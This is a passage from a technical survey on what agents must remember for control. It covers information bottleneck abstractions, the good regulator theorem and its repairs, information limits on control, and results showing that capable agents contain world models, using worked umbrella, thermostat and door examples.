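where t is the group that contains s. This is a version of the information bottleneck for deterministic groupings, with the expert's action as the relevant variable. They prove that a function of this quantity is an upper bound on the original objective. The bound can be loose, and the part that limits the loss of value becomes empty once the average divergence reaches 1/2. The replacement also penalises any departure from the expert's action probabilities, even where a different action would serve equally well.

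Abel and colleagues tested the method on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. The expert follows the optimal policy but takes a random action 5% of the time. Over 500 runs with different values of β, the best policies found with a single group fell short of the expert by about 0.45. Policies with two groups came close, probably because a good route is mostly steps up and to the right. They also show groupings with four, five and nine groups, all of which were enough to solve the maze. Raising β kept adding groups after performance stopped improving.

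Abel and colleagues reject the alternative of making one group of states for each action the expert takes. They argue that no such grouping exists when the expert acts at random, that it allows no loss, and that merging so many states can make learning harder. Their experiment showed that small groupings can represent a good policy, but it didn't test whether an agent could learn one from scratch with those groups.

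### Selective attention and retention

An agent in this maze can see where it is. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, treat agents that have only partial evidence about the state. An agent has *selective attention* if its internal state carries less information about the world than its latest observation does, and *selective retention* if its internal state carries less than its whole history does. Their objective for an agent that reacts only to its latest observation o is to minimise

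(1/β) I(o;a) + C,

where both the information and the cost C are averages per step over the long run. The solution has the same exponential form as Walsh's, but the distortion of an action now includes its expected effect on later costs.

One bit of memory can double an agent's reward. Suppose the world has two states that the agent can't tell apart. Each action sets the next state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the state changes. Without memory, the agent can do no better than act at random, which earns an average of 0.5 per step. With one bit of memory, it can alternate its actions and earn 1 per step.

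A clock that shows whether the step is odd or even would work just as well, and Fox and Tishby penalize attention to the clock at the same rate as attention to anything else. With information measured in natural units, the best policy ignores the clock when β is below 1. Above 1, the agent follows the clock, but only loosely at first. At β ≈ 1.37, it makes the scheduled choice 90% of the time, uses 0.53 bits and receives a reward of 0.82 per step.

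The penalty on using information can also change which source an agent should use. In another of their examples, a robot carries items along a corridor with two noisy sensors, one for its location (88% accurate) and one for whether it is loaded (70% accurate). When the penalty is high, the robot acts mostly at random and gets what little information it uses from its sensors. As the penalty falls, its actions become regular, and the clock becomes a better guide than the load sensor to whether it is carrying anything. When the penalty is low enough (high β), the robot unloads on schedule even when the sensors indicate that it is empty or at the wrong end.

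These results extend to agents with memory if one treats the memory as part of the world, so that reading it is an observation and writing to it is an action. But the optimisation is hard. Fox explains in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) that an agent can't use information it doesn't attend to and has no reason to attend to information it doesn't use. An agent that ignores a valuable sensor can therefore be at a local optimum, where it can improve only by changing its memory and its policy together.

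### What each choice of relevant variable costs

Prediction gives an agent much more to learn from than reward does. In the fruit-catching game, the agent can check a forecast against every new image, but it receives a reward only when the fruit lands. When Rakelly and colleagues added randomly placed coloured circles to the background, programs that learned directly from reward did poorly in both versions of the game. Programs that used the summary from action-conditioned prediction still did well.

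When memory is optimised for prediction, every predictable detail counts equally, even if it has no bearing on the agent's choices. Suppose the neighbour's blind, which was random before, now follows a 32-day rota with no shorter repeat. Remembering the day of the rota takes 5 bits and gives 5 bits about the blind's future positions, so it is worth the memory at any β above 1. Information about rain is worth keeping only when β is above 2.5. At β = 2, a memory optimised for predicting both the rain and the blind would hold the day of the rota and nothing about the sky, so the agent would do no better than a coin toss when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

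*Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity* (Berger and Machens, 2020) compares the two approaches on tasks from neuroscience. *Model compression* keeps everything in the history that helps predict observations. *Policy compression* keeps only what determines the actions of a policy the agent has already chosen. In both, the memory must contain enough information to compute its own next update.

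In one task, a monkey feels two vibrations three seconds apart and reports which had the higher frequency. The second vibration comes at a fixed time, so a predictive memory has to track both the first frequency and the time elapsed. With three possible frequencies and a delay of ten time steps, it would need 30 states during the delay, while a memory that keeps only what the policy requires would need three. The recorded brain activity did not show the precise timing that model compression implies, and a noisy version of policy compression reproduced its main features. This fits well-trained animals with a fixed habit, but the resemblance does not establish that their brains compress memory this way.

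Timing sometimes matters to the policy. In another task, a mouse hears a tone and must wait for a cue before it licks one of two water spouts. If the cue comes at a fixed time, a mouse that prepares its movement in advance has to track the delay. If the delay is random, the mouse can't prepare this way, and policy compression merges all the moments of waiting.

The weakness of policy compression appears when goals change. Suppose the agent catches a cold, and the penalty for getting wet rises from 1 to 3. It should then carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25, as it does on hazy mornings.

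| What the agent keeps | Bits kept | Bits about rain | Average cost, wet costs 1 | Average cost, wet costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light or dark | 1 | 0.278 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Clear or not clear | 0.81 | 0.172 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clear, hazy or dark | 1.5 | 0.301 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Which of the four skies | 2 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A summary that records only light or dark was perfect for the old goal but isn't enough for the new one. An agent that knows it may face either goal can serve both with 1.5 bits, which is still less than prediction requires. The saving shrinks as the list of possible goals grows, and the problem is harder still when the agent doesn't know its decisions in advance. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a summary able to serve every possible policy must hold at least as much information as the smallest summary that maximises action-conditioned prediction.

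Value-based compression also requires knowledge that a learning agent doesn't yet have. Walsh assumes known payoffs, Abel and colleagues assume an expert, and Berger and Machens assume an optimal policy. An agent that has none of these can't tell which details bear on its choices, and if it discards one too early it may never find out that it mattered. Berger and Machens suggest keeping the predictive memory until the agent is certain what matters, then switching to the smaller one. They concede that a full record of the history is often too large to start from, so an agent may have to begin with a coarse memory and refine it. For an agent whose goals are fixed and well understood, the smaller memory is clearly better. If the goals might change or aren't well understood, the extra bits kept for prediction protect the agent against losing details it later needs, though the rota shows that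 many extra bits can be required.

### When do different goals call for the same information?

The choice between prediction and value would matter less if agents with different goals tended to need the same distinctions. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds, in part, that a wide variety of agents will learn to use the same concepts. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 forum post, studies a simple version of this idea in which an agent sees the state of its environment, sends itself one of a limited number of messages, and acts on the message alone. The post examines when different payoffs favour the same way of assigning messages to states.

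One summary is rarely better than another for all payoffs. A theorem of David Blackwell's implies that every agent does at least as well with summary T as with summary T′ exactly when T′ can be produced from T by further processing. If it can, an agent with T can do that processing itself. Otherwise, T′ allows some pattern of states and actions that T does not, and some payoffs reward that pattern. So no grouping of states beats a different grouping with the same number of groups under all payoffs.

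A summary with more bits is therefore not always better. Light-or-dark carries more information about rain than clear-or-not does, but the agent with a cold is better off with clear-or-not.

What a single agent should remember can also change completely when its memory grows. Suppose a token lies on one of 12 squares in three rows of four. The agent earns 1 for naming the right row, 2 for naming the right column, and loses 100 for a wrong answer. If its memory can hold only one of three messages, the only safe plan is to record the row. With four messages, the agent should record the column, which is independent of the row, so nothing in the old memory is useful any more. *Natural Abstraction* proves that the best groupings of different sizes can be unrelated in this way, and that any grouping is the best one for some payoff.

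More agreement is possible if we restrict the payoffs or ask what most of them favour, rather than what all of them favour. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post, defends the weaker claim that different systems arrive at the same abstractions when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. It draws an analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. On this view, the systems may stop agreeing if the pressures change.

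## When does a limit on memory force an agent to keep a model of the world?

An agent that doesn't yet know which decision it will face has to keep more information than any single decision requires, because a grouping of states that suits one payoff can be useless for another. With enough possible decisions, it may have to keep everything its observations reveal about the state of the world. Its memory then amounts to a model, at least in the limited sense of a belief about which state the world is in. Several theorems are meant to show when this happens, but the most famous proves much less than the title of its paper suggests.

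### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates. They thought this made model-building compulsory for engineers, and hoped it would give brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive would have to model its surroundings. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people still dispute whether it shows what it claims. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, connects the theorem to computational mechanics, the field that introduced causal states.

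In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system has a state Y with a fixed probability distribution. The regulator sees Y and takes an action A, and Y and A together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible.

Suppose a regulator controls the heater in a room, and days are equally likely to be cold or mild. On a cold day, the room reaches 20°C with the heater on and 10°C with it off. On a mild day, it reaches 30°C with the heater on and 20°C with it off. A regulator that heats only on cold days keeps the room at 20°C every day, so H(Z) is zero.

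The proof shows that an optimal regulator never randomises between actions with different outcomes. If it did, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the distribution of Z more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. The only randomness left is between actions that lead to the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby regard as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes one action in each state, and they call this function from states to actions a model.

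John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this sets the standard for a model far too low. A regulator that just copies the state of a very complicated system to its output (the identity function) would count as a model of that system. In the heated room, a wire from an outdoor thermometer to the heater's switch would count too. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, rather than every good regulator, as the original paper's title claims.

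Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. If the heater were strong enough to bring the room to 45°C on any day, leaving it on all the time would be optimal by that measure too. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a later forum post, raised this objection and added that an ordinary thermostat, which models nothing, holds a room at the temperature its user chose. The post's author replied that a narrow range of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal, though it isn't sufficient. For example, a thermostat that produced every temperature between −25°C and 75°C equally often would average 25°C, but the room would usually be far too cold or too hot.

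### When the regulator sees only part of the state

Wentworth first repairs the theorem for a regulator that sees data X instead of the state itself, and that maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. After seeing x, the regulator should choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(y|x) U(a,y), summed over y,

where U(a,y) is the average utility of taking action a in state y. The data enter this formula only through p(y|x), the *posterior*, or belief state after seeing x. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it had worked out the posterior and thrown the data away.

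Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy, because a regulator can't minimise entropy one observation at a time. In the heated room, a regulator that heats only on mild days makes the temperature predictable on each kind of day, but the room is at 10°C half the time and 30°C the other half, so the temperature's entropy over all days is one bit.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that a regulator trying to minimise the entropy of outcomes gains nothing by randomising its actions or by responding differently to observations with equal posteriors. Suppose the regulator randomises between two actions after some observation. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions it would get by always taking one action or the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts, and higher unless the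 parts are identical. One of the two actions alone must therefore do at least as well as the mixture, and strictly better if the distributions differ. The same reasoning covers two observations with equal posteriors, because responding to them differently is equivalent to randomising after a single observation.

The post stresses that these results are about behaviour, not internal structure. A lookup table from skies to umbrella decisions satisfies them. Their converse does not hold, since an agent that leaves its umbrella at home under both clear and hazy skies may still be able to tell the two apart.

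### A memory between the evidence and the decision

Wentworth's main result gets from behaviour to memory by separating the evidence from the decision in time. The agent first sees X and stores a memory M computed from it. X is then gone. Next the agent learns G, which determines the decision problem it faces, and it chooses an action from M and G alone. The outcome depends on the action, the state Y and the problem G. (Wentworth uses the letter Y for the later data. Here Y is still the relevant variable, in this case the state of the system.)

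The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- The evidence arrives before the decision problem does, so the agent has to store it.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as few bits as optimal decisions allow.
- The possible problems are rich enough that whenever two observations give different posteriors, at least one value of G calls for different actions after them.

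Under these conditions, M(x) = M(x′) exactly when p(y|x) = p(y|x′).

To see why, consider the agent's whole strategy after seeing x, which is a list of the actions it would take for each possible g. The strategy's expected utility is

Σ p(g) Σ p(y|x) U(a_g, y, g),

summed over g and y, where a_g is the action it lists for g. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one strategy is optimal for each x.

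If x and x′ have the same posterior, every strategy has the same value under both, so they have the same optimal strategy. A minimal memory therefore doesn't distinguish them, because the extra bits would never affect a choice.

If x and x′ have different posteriors, then by richness there is some g for which the best actions differ. An optimal agent must therefore act differently after x than after x′ when it receives that g. It chooses its action using only M and g, and g is the same in both cases, so M must differ.

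Together, these arguments show that M is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y, the same summary that the bottleneck approaches as β grows without limit. The agent was rewarded only for its decisions, not for predicting the state, but the decisions are varied enough to require everything that X reveals about Y. The smallest memory sufficient for control is therefore also the smallest sufficient for inferring the state.

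### The umbrella with a late threshold

One bit about the sky was enough when the agent knew to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeded 0.5. Now suppose the agent looks at the sky at dawn but learns the threshold only when it leaves. On some days it wears a good suit, so it loses 4 points for getting wet and 1 for carrying an umbrella needlessly, and the threshold is 0.2. On other days it has heavy luggage, so the penalties are reversed and the threshold is 0.8. On ordinary days it loses 1 point for either mistake, and the threshold is 0.5. The three kinds of day are equally common.

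| Sky | Chance of rain | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Hazy | 0.3 | Carry | Leave | Leave |
| Grey | 0.7 | Carry | Carry | Leave |
| Black | 0.9 | Carry | Carry | Carry |

Every row is different, so an optimal agent has to tell all four skies apart, which takes two bits of memory instead of one. The threshold of 0.2 separates clear from hazy, 0.5 separates hazy from grey, and 0.8 separates grey from black. The neighbour's blind doesn't change the chance of rain, so no threshold requires a third bit to store it.

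| What the agent keeps | Bits kept | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.500 |
| Light or dark | 1 | 0.400 |
| Clear, hazy or dark | 1.5 | 0.358 |
| Which of the four skies | 2 | 0.317 |
| Sky and blind | 3 | 0.317 |

### What happens without each condition

The table shows that an agent needs only one bit of memory if it doesn't have to be optimal and can tolerate an average loss of 0.4. We can then no longer work out the chance of rain from its memory.

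If the agent learns the threshold at dawn, together with the sky, it can decide immediately and store only the decision. This takes one bit on ordinary days and 0.81 bits on the others, when three of the four skies lead to the same choice. If it also leaves at dawn, it needs no memory. The agent's choices are the same as before, so it is the wait for the threshold that forces it to hold a belief about rain.

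Without a limit on memory, the agent can keep the whole observation, including the blind, and work out the chance of rain only when it needs it. Its memory is then the identity function again, this time inside the agent. The agent can compute the posterior from this memory, but it can also compute many irrelevant facts about the morning, and nothing in the agent has yet separated the posterior from those facts.

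Richness depends on which decisions are possible, not how many. Thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 pose three different problems, but all three lie between the hazy sky's 0.3 and the grey sky's 0.7, so the agent still needs to remember only whether the sky was light or dark. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, a set of thresholds is rich when at least one lies between every two neighbouring forecasts. If the agent's evidence could justify any probability, a rich set would need thresholds arbitrarily close together.

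A fixed limit on memory also differs from a penalty on storage. With two memory values, the agent with the late threshold can't be optimal. With four, an optimal agent has to use one for each sky and can't also record the blind. With eight, it can record both, so the limit no longer forces it to discard anything. A fixed limit therefore produces the minimal model only when it allows exactly as many memory values as an optimal agent needs.

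### How strong the conclusion is

Exact optimality is as strict as exact sufficiency. If the agent wears its suit on only one day in a million, merging the clear and hazy skies raises the average loss by about a ten-millionth of a point, but under the theorem an optimal agent must still keep them apart. A nearly optimal agent could drop many such distinctions.

The theorem also determines what M distinguishes, but not how M represents it. The agent could store the chance of rain as a number, the name of the sky, an arbitrary label from 1 to 4, or the three decisions in a row of the table. These are equivalent because each can be converted into the others. Someone who inspected the agent's memory might therefore find a list of decisions where they expected a description of the weather.

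The agent's memory may not even contain the probabilities. If the chance of rain under a clear sky were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the same four labels and the same actions would still be optimal. An observer who already knows how skies relate to rain can translate the label for "clear" into a 10% chance, but one who knows only the agent's memory and its choices at the three thresholds can conclude only that the chance is below 20%. The second observer would need to see the agent's choices at many more thresholds to recover the exact figure.

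"Model" can also mean a representation of how the parts of a system affect one another, or of how the system changes over time. The theorem doesn't establish that M contains either kind of model. It concerns a belief about the state and, like belief-state updates, takes the relationship between X and Y as given.

One commenter on Wentworth's post read it as nearly proving that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. This could be true, but the theorem supports it only to the extent that its conditions hold. Training doesn't make a network exactly optimal, and it may not penalise storing irrelevant information. An open-ended task does make the richness condition more plausible, because it presents many problems that depend on the same facts.

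### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, with no assumption about optimality or a penalty on memory use. They do this by changing what it means to have a model. In their definition, the model belongs partly to an observer, who interprets the agent's internal states as beliefs.

The agent has an internal state m that determines its action. The environment has a state y that changes in response to the action and produces a sensor reading, which then changes m. Everything is deterministic. An observer chooses a *good set* of pairs (m,y) to represent what the agent is supposed to achieve. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set* R that the pair (m,y) never leaves once it is inside.

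The observer can then read the agent's beliefs off R:

ψ(m) = all y such that (m,y) is in R.

An agent in state m is interpreted as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(m). Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After the agent acts, its new belief includes every state that the action could lead to from ψ(m), except those that the sensor reading rules out. The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, because the agent may forget.

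For example, suppose a thermostat has one bit of memory. The temperature rises by 1°C per step while the heater is on and falls by 1°C per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when it senses 19°C or less and off when it senses 21°C or more. At 20°C, it leaves the heater as it is. The good set contains all temperatures from 18°C to 22°C.

| Regulating set the observer chooses | Belief when the heater is on | Belief when the heater is off |
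|---|---|---|
| The cycle between 19°C and 21°C | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 |
| The largest possible set | 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 19, 20, 21 or 22 |

In the first row, the heater is on and the temperature is 19°C or 20°C, so it will rise to 20°C or 21°C. If the sensor then shows 21°C, the heater goes off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. If it shows 20°C, the heater stays on and the belief is again "19 or 20", because a one-bit memory can't store the fact that the temperature is exactly 20°C.

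The two rows describe the same device. Virgo and colleagues accept that different observers can attribute different beliefs to it, and they don't think that one attribution has to be correct. The patterns in the device's behaviour that make an attribution possible are still real.

Because the theorem covers every regulator, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. It keeps the door where it should be, so under the theorem it has a belief, but that belief never changes. A detective who gradually eliminates suspects, by contrast, has beliefs that track the case closely. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject this inference because of examples like the doorstop. Their theorem also places no lower limit on memory, since the doorstop keeps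 zero bits about its surroundings and still has a model in their sense. They also note that it isn't obvious how to extend the result to environments that involve chance.

### How many bits does control require?

A different kind of theorem leaves models aside and counts bits. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, and compare a controller that observes the system's state with a blind one. Let Y be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y′ the state afterwards. Their inequality is

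H(Y) − H(Y′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(Y;A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind controller can achieve.

In the simplest example, the system is a 0 or a 1, with both values equally likely, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the value, the controller can't reduce the entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. If it observes the value, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which uses one bit of information to remove the full bit of entropy. If the controller also had a reset button that turned either value into 0, it could remove the same bit of entropy without observing the value.

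Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, observe that a controller with information works like a collection of blind controllers, each acting on a narrower range of states. This leads to a short proof. Once the action a is fixed, the controller is doing what a blind controller could do to a system with the distribution p(y|a), so H(Y|a) − H(Y′|a) is at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over actions gives

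H(Y|A) − H(Y′|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

H(Y|A) equals H(Y) − I(Y;A), and H(Y′|A) is at most H(Y′). Substituting both gives the inequality.

The proof works only if ΔH_blind is the best blind result over all starting distributions, which weakens the popular summary that each bit of information adds at most one bit of control. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be on any of four shelves. One lever moves it to a bench if it is on shelf 1 or 2, and another does so if it is on shelf 3 or 4. The controller can pull only one lever. A blind controller reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that receives one bit, specifying which pair of shelves holds the parcel, can always move it to the bench and reduce the entropy to zero. That one bit improves the result by 1.5 bits. The inequality still holds because ΔH_blind is about 1.58 bits, which a single lever achieves when the parcel is equally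 likely to start on the bench, on the lever's first shelf or on its second.

For an agent that chooses its action from memory alone, the data processing inequality extends the bound to the memory:

I(Y;M) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y′) − ΔH_blind.

If an agent reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could from any starting point, its memory must carry at least the difference in bits of information about the state. *Proof Explained*, a forum post that works through the theorem, describes it as a *selection theorem*, a result about what an agent must be like if it performs well enough. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one doesn't require the agent to be optimal or its memory to be minimal.

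However, the bound implies very little about what the agent remembers. It doesn't distinguish the wire in the heated room, which carries one bit about the weather, from a memory that holds the same bit in a more sophisticated form. It also implies nothing about agents that perform no better than the best blind controller, or about goals that don't involve reducing entropy.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) presents the inequality as a limit on a single act of control. A controller holding an unstable system in place faces that limit at every step. Touchette and Lloyd work this out for a chaotic system, in which small differences grow exponentially. If every available action at least doubles the uncertainty about the system's position at each step, the uncertainty keeps growing unless the controller measures the position. To keep the position within a given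 interval, the controller has to locate it within a range half as wide, so it needs at least one new bit of information at every step.

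## What must an agent remember if it is only nearly optimal?

Wentworth's theorem that a memory must hold the belief state applies only to agents that always decide optimally, and no trained agent does. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead give results for agents whose regret is small. Some of these results are about what the agent must know of the rules of its world, and others are about what it must remember of its history. An agent can need detailed knowledge of the rules but hardly any memory of its past, so a result about the rules doesn't establish what the agent must remember.

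### Reading the rules off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the full state of its world. The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goal is a series of steps to complete in order, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

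Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. Someone who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving a robot a goal with two branches. The robot will push the door 100 times, and its first action commits it to either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings". A perfect robot commits to "more than k" for every k below 70 and to "at most k" from 70 upwards. The value of k where it switches reveals the door's probability of opening, without anyone looking inside the robot or watching it push.

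An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but it can't be far off, because one branch soon becomes much more likely than the other. For agents that don't randomise, Richens and colleagues prove that this method recovers each transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.07. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the possible success rate (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within about 0.02, if the guarantee extends to goals of depth 10,001. The agent may know much less about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 can be nearly five times as large as the probability.

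The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step, and it stays optimal whatever value a transition probability takes. So its choices give no information about that probability.

They also tried the method on agents trained from random experience in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Low average regret therefore seems to be enough to recover a good model, at least in a small world.

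The variety of goals matters as much as their length. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly log₂ m bits per state about its environment, where m is the number of actions. The proof assumes an observer with a uniform prior over environments. For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits in total, while the full transition table has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that pursues one reward can therefore do without most of the table.

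Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become general, however it is trained, without learning a model of its world. Their proof shows that an observer can compute the model from the agent's choices but, as they acknowledge, not that the agent uses a model to plan. An observer could also compute the model from the choices of a robot that looked up the right commitment for each k in a stored list.

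The goals also come close to requiring the agent to state the probability, since committing to a result over 100 pushes means forecasting how the door will behave. An agent could be poor at these goals even if it is excellent at the tasks people usually set. But the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would probably work too.

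### Agents that randomise or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. A robot that chooses between the two branches by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The extension therefore requires δ to be below ½. For 100 pushes, the error bound is 0.07 when δ = 0.1 and 0.13 when δ = 0.45.

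Simpler goals can also reveal the probability that the door opens. Suppose the robot must commit either to a run of openings or to a single failure. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row have probability 0.343, a single failure has probability 0.3, and four openings in a row have probability 0.240. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. These two choices show that the door opens on between 68% and 72% of pushes. Cifuentes proves that for deterministic agents such two-branch goals are enough to recover every transition probability, with an error that shrinks like (log n)/n.

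The other extension covers agents that see only part of the state, or even none of it. Even a blind agent has to know how its world works, because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. At the start, the agent only has to know which branch is more likely. After its first action, it can do no better than move at random until it happens to have made all the required attempts, and it may never find out whether it succeeded.

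This agent needs to know the rules but doesn't need to remember its observations, so the theorem doesn't limit what the agent may forget. Cifuentes also points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. If all states look alike, the optimal policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policies. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result, because moving at random is slow.

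### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets from knowledge to memory, and assumes only that regret is low on average. The method reduces every prediction to a two-way bet. An event has probability p, and the agent wins if it bets on the side that comes true. The *margin*, m = |p − ½|, measures how far the event is from a coin toss. The better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, it wins with probability

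(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

Nayebi measures regret, δ, as the fraction of the best achievable winning chance that the agent gives up. Dividing the shortfall, 2mw, by the best chance, ½ + m, gives

δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

The fraction on the right grows with m. For any bet with a margin of at least γ, therefore,

w ≤ δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

At a margin of 0.25, c is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 makes the wrong bet with probability at most 0.075. The same regret permits different error rates at other margins:

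| Probability of the event | Margin | Largest chance of the wrong bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | No limit |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 5.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 5% |

When the regret is an average over many bets, the limit also depends on how many of the bets have a clear answer. Suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. The agent is then wrong on those bets at most 15% of the time on average. If only one bet in ten has such a margin, the limit rises to 75%, which restricts the agent very little.

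Nayebi applies this to the commitments about the door. If the average regret over all states, actions and values of k is at most δ̄, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

for any choice of γ between 0 and ½, with n the number of attempts. With γ = 0.25, δ̄ = 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the first two terms add up to 0.017 + 0.075 = 0.092.

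More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. If a robot estimates that the door opens on 75% of pushes when the true rate is 70%, it commits wrongly only when k lies between 70% and 75% of the attempts. It fails almost completely on those goals, which make up one in twenty. Its average regret and its error are both about 0.05, however long the goals are. The guarantee of Richens and colleagues requires competence on every goal, so it does not cover this robot.

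The recovered model predicts the results of actions, provided that the agent's choice of action works like an experimenter's intervention, but it can't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi compares two worlds in which a hidden fair coin sets the next state to 0 or 1. The agent's action makes no difference in the first world, while action 1 reverses the result in the second. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities, because each action leads to each state half the time. Suppose the agent takes action 0 and state 1 follows. If it had taken action 1 instead, the next state would still have been 1 in the first world, but 0 in the second.

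### When may memory merge two histories?

For agents with partial evidence, Nayebi's bets are about the tests used in predictive state representations. These tests never refer to hidden states, so the bets avoid the oddity of Cifuentes's goals, which do refer to them.

Suppose two histories end with the same grey sky, but one includes a rainy week and the other a sunny week. Rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.75 after the rainy week and 0.25 after the sunny one. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet on rain with the same probability, q. It bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the rainy week and q after the sunny one, which averages ½ whatever q is. Its average regret is therefore c(0.25)/2, or one third.

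The general theorem considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Someone draws a pair and a test at random. Let A be the probability that the memory merges the pair and that the test calls for opposite bets on the two histories, each with a margin of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ A · c(γ)/2.

With an average regret of 0.05 and γ = 0.25, A is at most 0.15. How much merging this allows depends on the tests. If half of them call for opposite bets on each pair, the agent can merge at most 30% of the pairs. If only one in ten does, A is at most 0.1 even when the agent merges every pair, so the theorem doesn't rule this out.

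Like the umbrella decisions, these bets need not reveal the probabilities behind them, and Nayebi proves that this can hold even for an optimal agent's answers to every such bet. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is then an estimate of the event's probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of this estimate is at most

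2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05, this bound only limits the typical error to 0.32. With an average regret of 0.001, the limit falls to 0.07. The bound is loose at ordinary levels of regret because misjudging a probability causes little loss. If an agent believes the chance of rain is 80% when it is 70%, it chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance is between the two, and it then loses at most 0.1. Its average loss over all lotteries is 0.005. A nearly optimal agent can therefore hold much rougher beliefs than the exact belief state.

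### Two environments that share a fork

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. It sees the current state and its goal, and has to work out the rest from experience. Suppose two environments share a fork, a state that every nearly optimal policy reaches at time t with probability at least ρ. The good actions at the fork differ between the two environments, and in each one, any other action loses at least g points of future reward. Rewards are discounted by a factor d at each step.

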